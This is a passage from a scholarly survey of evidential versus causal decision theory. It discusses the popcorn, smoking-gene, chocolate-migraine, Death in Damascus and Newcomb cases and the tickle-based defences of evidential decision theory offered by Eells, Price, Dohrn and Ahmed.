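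Sobel then lets her deliberate as Eells recommends. EDT favours going, so she begins to incline that way. She treats this inclination as evidence, and since going is a sign of popcorn, she now thinks popcorn more likely. The next calculation therefore favours going even more. By the end, the act may well add no further evidence, but only because she is now convinced that there is popcorn whether she goes or stays. If her probability of popcorn has settled at 0.9, going is worth 8 and staying −4.5. She goes and finds no popcorn.

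In *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), Eells replied that this is not a genuine counterexample to EDT or to his theory of deliberation. Her reasoning is odd. She knows that her first lean towards going came from a calculation, not from the sign, so it is unclear why it should persuade her that the sign is flashing. If the sign works by giving people a craving, she can check whether she has one. If it works without affecting her beliefs or desires, the case violates the premise about choice.

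Neither answer covers every version of the story. Sobel noted that the same probabilities could arise because a manager reliably predicts whether she will come and stocks popcorn accordingly. Her inclination would then be real evidence about the prediction, whatever caused that inclination. But it is less clear in this version that going is a mistake. If she has learned that she is about to go, and the manager is good at predicting this, CDT will also recommend going once she updates her probabilities.

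Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, found it plausible that the two theories would agree in Newcomb problems for ideal agents who attend to metatickles, but argued that they would still diverge in some problems where neither act is better in every state. Eells and Sober's proof is open to this objection because it makes the probability of the outcome equal for both acts without fixing what it should be. In the popcorn case, going is better if the probability of popcorn is above 0.4, and staying is better if it is below.

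### Where deliberation stops

Ahmed suggests that an agent who does not know her desires can learn about them by deliberating. If she becomes confident that she will smoke, she can infer that she wants to. Schwarz objects that this information comes either too late or too early. Once she is certain that she will smoke, abstaining has probability zero, so EDT can no longer assign it a value. While she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

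Brian Skyrms had modeled this difficulty in 1982. As Huttegger presents the model, Skyrms assumed that the agent's probability of choosing an act rises as long as that act has the higher evidential value, and that the correlation between act and state fades steadily to zero as she approaches certainty about what she will do. Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, but the smoking case has the same structure. Let q be the agent's probability that she will smoke, and suppose, for illustration, that smoking raises her probability of cancer by 1.68 × q × (1 − q). The increase is 0.42 when she is undecided (q = 0.5) and zero when she is certain.

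EDT favours abstaining as long as the difference is above 0.01. An undecided agent therefore leans towards abstaining, q falls, and the difference shrinks. When q reaches about 0.006, the difference is exactly 0.01 and the two acts are equally good. If q fell any further, smoking would look better and q would rise again. So she stays there, almost sure that she will abstain but unable to settle on it. She smokes only if she was more than 99.4 per cent sure at the start that she would.

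Eells answered that deliberators feel an urgency to act, which ends their indecision in the later stages of deliberation. Huttegger objects that an agent's impatience is not part of the preferences that EDT works with, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. He adds that it is unclear why urgency should push the agent towards the act that CDT recommends rather than the other.

Skyrms (1990) proved a more general result in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Suppose the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously during deliberation, and the agent never leaves herself open to a set of bets on which she is bound to lose. Then no model of deliberation makes the evidential and causal values converge from every coherent starting point.

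The proof uses a "nice demon" who has predicted her act and, if the prediction was correct, gives her 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that the demon is right. If she later gave some probability to a mistake, a bettor could buy a bet on a mistake from her now for nothing and sell it back to her then at a profit. So she must stay certain, and the evidential values stay at 1 and 2 throughout. But the causal values are 1 and 0 once she has settled on the first act, and 0 and 2 once she has settled on the second.

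This damages the defence less than it might seem to. EDT would lead her to the second act, and CDT would then also recommend it, so the theories recommend the same act even though they assign different values. The proof also depends on an agent who is certain from the start that her act will match the state. Skyrms concedes that a defender of EDT might say a rational agent of the right kind should not begin with such beliefs.

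Huttegger's own model changes the assumption that makes the agent get stuck. He lets the correlation fade as she deliberates, whether or not she is close to a decision. When smoking and abstaining are equally good, her act is still correlated with cancer, so she may have more to learn, and Huttegger sees no reason why a sophisticated agent should stop thinking there. As she continues, the difference falls below 0.01, smoking begins to look better, and she ends up certain that she will smoke. The correlation need not disappear completely for this to happen. But the model assumes that reflection will weaken the correlation, and Huttegger agrees that this is the most questionable part.

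The change does not help with every kind of problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies the model to a woman, Tereza, who learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow and must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where she will be and will go there. Surviving is worth 10, dying 0, and fleeing costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
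|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

On simple versions of CDT, each option looks worse to Tereza as soon as she leans towards it. On James Joyce's more sophisticated version, she flees with a probability of 0.474 if the prediction is 99 per cent reliable. On EDT, the options are equally good when Pr(Aleppo | stay) and Pr(Aleppo | flee) add up to 0.9. Khan thinks it plausible that deliberation would move these two probabilities towards each other at the same rate. Their sum would then stay constant, so Tereza would stay if it started above 0.9 and flee if it started below. She could reach a 0.474 probability of fleeing by deliberating only if the two probabilities moved at unequal rates and met at exactly the right moment.

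In Newcomb's problem and the smoking case, by contrast, the acts are equally good when the difference between the two probabilities has a certain value. As the probabilities converge, the difference must pass that value, however fast each probability changes. The theories' agreement is therefore robust in the medical cases. The Popcorn Problem is more like Tereza's, since either act can be better once the correlation is gone.

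Huttegger allows that agreement can fail even in the medical cases. An agent might believe that hidden factors affect how she chooses and that someone else knows more about them than she can learn by reflection, and he does not think this irrational. But she then cannot regard her choice as resting only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts, so she does not expect to be fully effective as an agent. He adds that a causal decision theorist in her position is no better off in this respect and may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

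This limit is close to the premise about slips, though Huttegger's hidden factors affect the choice itself and a slip comes after it. Both confine the agreement between the two theories to agents who think that nothing connected with the outcome interferes with what they do. The two accounts differ about other agents, such as the woman who does what she chose 97 per cent of the time but slips more often if she has the gene. Eells and Sober would discount EDT's bad advice to her because they consider her problem to that extent unsuitable for decision theory. Huttegger accepts that the two theories conflict in cases like hers.

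## Price's and Ahmed's defences of evidential decision theory

Eells and Sober's agent has to know her own beliefs and desires. Huw Price, who published *Against Causal Decision Theory* in the same year as their paper, required her to consider only what reason she would have for abstaining.

### The chocolate-lover's motive

In *Agency and Probabilistic Causality* (1991), Price describes a chocolate-lover who suffers from migraines. Researchers have found that a pre-migrainous state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and that chocolate itself does not cause migraine. In *Egan and Agents*, Dohrn calls the man Coco and adds numbers. A migraine has a utility of −100 for him, and chocolate has a utility of 1. The state always leads to migraine, and nothing else does. Coco's probability of being in the state is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he does not. The expected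 utility under EDT then seems to be −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining.

The figure of 0.2 is for people who abstain from chocolate, many of whom don't want any. Coco does want some, and would abstain only to avoid the bad news that eating would bring. That motive explains his abstaining without any mention of the state. Price appealed to the principle of total evidence, which says that a probability judgement should take into account all the relevant evidence available. Coco's evidence includes his motive, so he needs to know how common the state is among people who abstain to avoid the news. Price thought that Coco could not assess this probability and should therefore ignore the correlation, as he ignores other unknown features of his situation. But Coco knows that he would enjoy the chocolate, so he should eat it.

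It is not obvious that Coco may ignore a probability just because he does not know it. With 100 points at stake, he has good reason to guess it. Price and Liu (2018) avoid this difficulty in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* by claiming that people who would otherwise smoke, but give up to lower their probability of cancer, have the smoking gene just as often as smokers do.

An invented population shows how this could be so. Of a thousand people, half have the gene. Among the carriers 400 want to smoke, and among the others 100 do. One in ten of those who want to smoke abstains because smoking would be bad news:

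| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| Want to smoke but abstain to avoid the news | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Do not want to smoke | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Only about a quarter of all abstainers have the gene. But an agent who would abstain only to avoid the news belongs in the middle row, where the gene is as common as it is among smokers. With the cancer risks used earlier, EDT assigns −65 to smoking and −66 to abstaining, the same values as with the metatickle.

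This works because the motive leads carriers and non-carriers to abstain equally often. Suppose the gene makes the desire to smoke stronger, so that the thought of bad news stops only 5 per cent of the carriers who want to smoke but 30 per cent of the non-carriers. The middle row then has 20 carriers and 30 non-carriers, and the gene is half as common there as among smokers. EDT gives about −68 for smoking and −38 for abstaining. To rule this out, the agent has to know how strong her desire is as well as what her motive would be. Price's argument therefore still relies on Eells and Sober's premise about choice and on part of their premise about self-knowledge. It also does not cover slips, since a motive for choosing does not explain an act that the agent did not choose.

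### Does "free" mean "uncaused"?

Price held that when Coco deliberates, he must assume that whether he eats is up to him and that his decision will depend on his beliefs and desires in the usual way. Coco therefore need not accept that eating is correlated with the migraine state whatever his reasons for eating. Peter Menzies and Price developed this idea in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), where they defined "agent probabilities" as the probabilities of outcomes given an act, assuming that the agent performs the act freely and from scratch.

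A causal theorist will suspect that the word "free" tacitly expresses a causal belief. If a free act is one that the gene has no part in producing, smoking freely cannot be evidence of the gene. The probability of the gene stays at 0.5 on either act, so EDT gives −44 for smoking and −45 for abstaining, the same values CDT gave in the original example. But this agreement follows from the definition of a free act, and agent probabilities look like causal beliefs under another name.

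The argument from motives does not have this problem. It gives −65 and −66 because the agent keeps the evidence her desire provides and asks only which group she belongs to. Researchers could in principle answer that question with a survey comparing cancer rates among smokers and among those who gave up for her reason. Price and Liu insist on evidence of this kind, and say that a causal theorist must show abstaining is ineffective without relying on the causal facts in dispute.

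In the philosophers' example, though, nobody has carried out the survey. The agent infers what it would show from her belief that the gene acts through desire. She uses this causal belief only as evidence about which statistics apply to her, and Eells had allowed causal belief the same role.

### Dohrn's objection

If Coco may ignore what his act reveals about him, so may others, and sometimes that would be dangerous. Dohrn tests Price's argument on a case by Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Pressing seems foolish. Yet if Paul ignores the link between pressing and being a psychopath, as Coco ignores the link between chocolate and migraine, he has good reason to press.

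Dohrn thinks Price took the argument too far. The migraine state makes chocolate attractive, so if Coco eats some, he is probably in the state, however rational his decision. The only probability he does not know is how likely he is to be in the state if he abstains to avoid the news that he is in it. Paul does not have this problem, because the button cannot kill him if he does not press it, whatever his motive.

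This division between a known and an unknown probability is hard to maintain. Coco's overall probability of being in the state is an average of his probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely he thinks each act is. Dohrn puts the overall probability at 0.25. If Coco thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of eating the chocolate, and he would abstain only to avoid the news, his probability of the state given abstaining must be about 0.18. That probability can remain unknown only if he assigns no probabilities to his own choices.

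Dohrn himself proposes that, for this decision only, Coco should assign the same probability of the state to both acts. The average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55, which gives −54 for eating and −55 for abstaining. Dohrn argues that because Coco already knows his act will make no difference to the state, unequal probabilities are bound to mislead him about one of his options.

The proposal gives the right answer, but it applies only to features of the world that the agent believes her act does not influence, so her causal beliefs determine which probabilities she may use. Dohrn acknowledges borrowing this from CDT, and the same rule leads Dohrn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The proposal is closer to a compromise between the two theories than to a defence of EDT.

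### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price came to accept a close connection between agent probabilities and causal beliefs, but reversed the usual order of explanation. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) modelled his account of causation on David Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain how confident a rational person should be. Price proposed defining causation by how beliefs about it constrain the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deliberation. To believe that smoking causes cancer is then, roughly, to hold that someone deciding whether to smoke should treat smoking as raising her probability of cancer.

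On this view, a lasting conflict between EDT and CDT is a sign that someone has misjudged what causes what. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Price had already claimed in 1992 that anyone who thinks the contents of Newcomb's box depend evidentially on her choice must also think they depend on it causally. Price sides with causal theorists in realistic cases such as the smoking gene, and takes one box in what he calls the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem.

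James Woodward objected that Menzies and Price had made causation implausibly subjective. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) replied that their view was closer to Woodward's than Woodward believed, but conceded that it lacked some elements Woodward rightly stressed. In *The Practical Arrow*, Price (2024) still thought it important to distinguish agents from spectators.

Price and Liu turn this view into a dilemma for causal theorists, using an example that Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. Price and Liu add that saying it costs him twopence. The bill is either already in the envelope or not, so CDT seems to recommend saving the twopence. This assumes that saying "Click!" does not cause the bill's absence. If the causal theorist assumes this because causes never come after their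 effects, she has to explain why rational people should let a rule about time order guide their choices. If she instead counts as causes whatever it is rational to use as a means, she cannot know whether "Click!" is a cause until she knows whether saying it is rational, so CDT cannot settle whether he should say it.

She might answer that the envelope would have held no bill even if the man had kept quiet. Price and Liu reply that this is what is in dispute. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow responds to Price's related argument about agents who know about the future, and maintains that such cases pose no new threat to a suitable version of CDT.

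The dilemma does not arise for the smoking gene, because people who give up smoking to avoid bad news get cancer as often as smokers do. By contrast, people who say "Click!" avoid bills, and people who take one box usually get the million. A philosopher who thinks causation is entirely objective can therefore reject the dilemma and still accept Price and Liu's treatment of the medical cases.

### Ahmed's tickle defence

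Ahmed discussed the medical cases in a 2005 article, *Evidential Decision Theory and medical Newcomb problems*, and again in 2014 in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In the later work he rests the tickle defence on two premises much like Eells and Sober's premises about choice and self-knowledge. The first is that the lesion leads to smoking only through the agent's present desires and beliefs. The second is that she knows enough about these desires and beliefs that she learns nothing more about them from her act.

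Ahmed, however, defends the first premise on different grounds from Eells and Sober, who tied it to what rational choice is. He presents it as the most plausible account of how a lesion would work, since addictive drugs also act by increasing desire. As for slips, he can reply that the agent's real option is only to try to smoke.

Ahmed's defence covers less than Eells and Sober's in one respect. He assumes that the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, an assumption that Eells and Sober dropped. To cover interactive forks as well, he would have to extend his first premise to everything connected with cancer that might affect the choice.

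Schwarz sets out another of Ahmed's arguments, which is meant to require less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT recommends abstaining. The agent knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. If she then abstains, she learns that she is the kind of person who acts on such reasons, but nothing about whether she has the gene. Smoking cannot be evidence about the gene either, because her overall probability of having it is a weighted average of the probabilities given each act. So smoking is not worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

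This is close to Price's argument from motives and has the same weakness. People with a weak desire to smoke might act on her reason more often than people with a strong desire. Abstaining for this reason would then still be evidence that her desire is weak.

### Schwarz's revised case

Schwarz constructs an example in which the reason influences only people without the gene. The gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene, but she does not know this and cannot tell by introspection how strong her desire is. Her preferences are the same as in the original case.

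Suppose that half the population has the gene, that smoking is worth 200 to carriers and 1 to everyone else, and that everyone follows EDT. The carriers all smoke and the others all abstain. Smoking would therefore show that the agent has the gene, with its 0.8 chance of cancer, and abstaining would show that she has only a 0.1 chance. If she is a non-carrier, then by her actual utilities EDT gives −79 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, while CDT gives −44 for smoking and −45 for abstaining. She follows EDT and abstains, which loses her the 1 point that smoking is worth to her without reducing her chance of cancer.

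Schwarz notes that the agent does not meet one of the conditions in Ahmed's argument. She does not know that smoking would be worse news, because she would welcome it if she turned out to be a carrier. Ahmed's argument thus still requires her to know something about her desires, namely which act would be worse news, all things considered, though it does not require a full description of them.

The case is strange because the agent could find out whether she has the overwhelming desire just by asking herself whether she would accept cancer for the sake of smoking, and it is hard to imagine someone who could not answer. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the example is coherent, but thinks that if it is, it is a problem for EDT whether or not it is realistic. That would be true if EDT had to give good advice in every coherent case. Ahmed's chapter defends the narrower claim that EDT does not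 give obviously wrong advice in realistic cases.

### One box or two

The two defences also have different aims. As Huttegger describes it, Eells and Jeffrey wanted to bring EDT closer to causal intuitions in Newcomb-style problems. Eells hoped EDT would also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Ahmed wants it to recommend taking only one, and he needs EDT to agree with causal decision theory only in the medical cases, where nearly everyone thinks abstaining is a mistake.

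Price's argument from motives suits this narrower aim. Dohrn points out that people abstain from chocolate for different reasons, but we can expect everyone who takes one box to do so for the same reason, that it is good news. An agent who takes one box for that reason has no reason to doubt that the statistics for other one-boxers apply to her.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend the best-known argument for one-boxing, that people who follow EDT can expect to end up richer. They were answering Frank Arntzenius, who had described a case in which EDT would predictably do worse. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, again argues that people make better decisions by thinking about what their choices reveal instead of what they cause. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives another case in which EDT does worse, involving a series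 of choices, and argues that almost any theory does worse than its rival in some cases.

Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. In one, Alice and Bob can each take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. EDT recommends that Alice leave her $1,000 if she thinks Bob is more than 50.05 per cent likely to choose as she does. Schwarz agrees that this advice is not obviously wrong, but thinks that other Newcomb problems could easily occur. In his example, the agent has taken a pill that blocks memories, and an experimenter predicts her choice today from the choice she made yesterday, which she has forgotten.

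Ahmed cannot keep these results if he applies Eells and Sober's premises everywhere. Alice's choice would then be no evidence about Bob's, as with the metatickle and van Fraassen's prisoners, and EDT would recommend taking the $1,000. Ahmed holds that Alice and Bob may also resemble each other in how they reason or carry out their decisions. But a gene could also affect how people reason, and if it did, the tickle defence would not apply and EDT might recommend giving up smoking. Eells and Sober's premises rule out such a gene, whereas Ahmed has to argue that real genes do not work that way.
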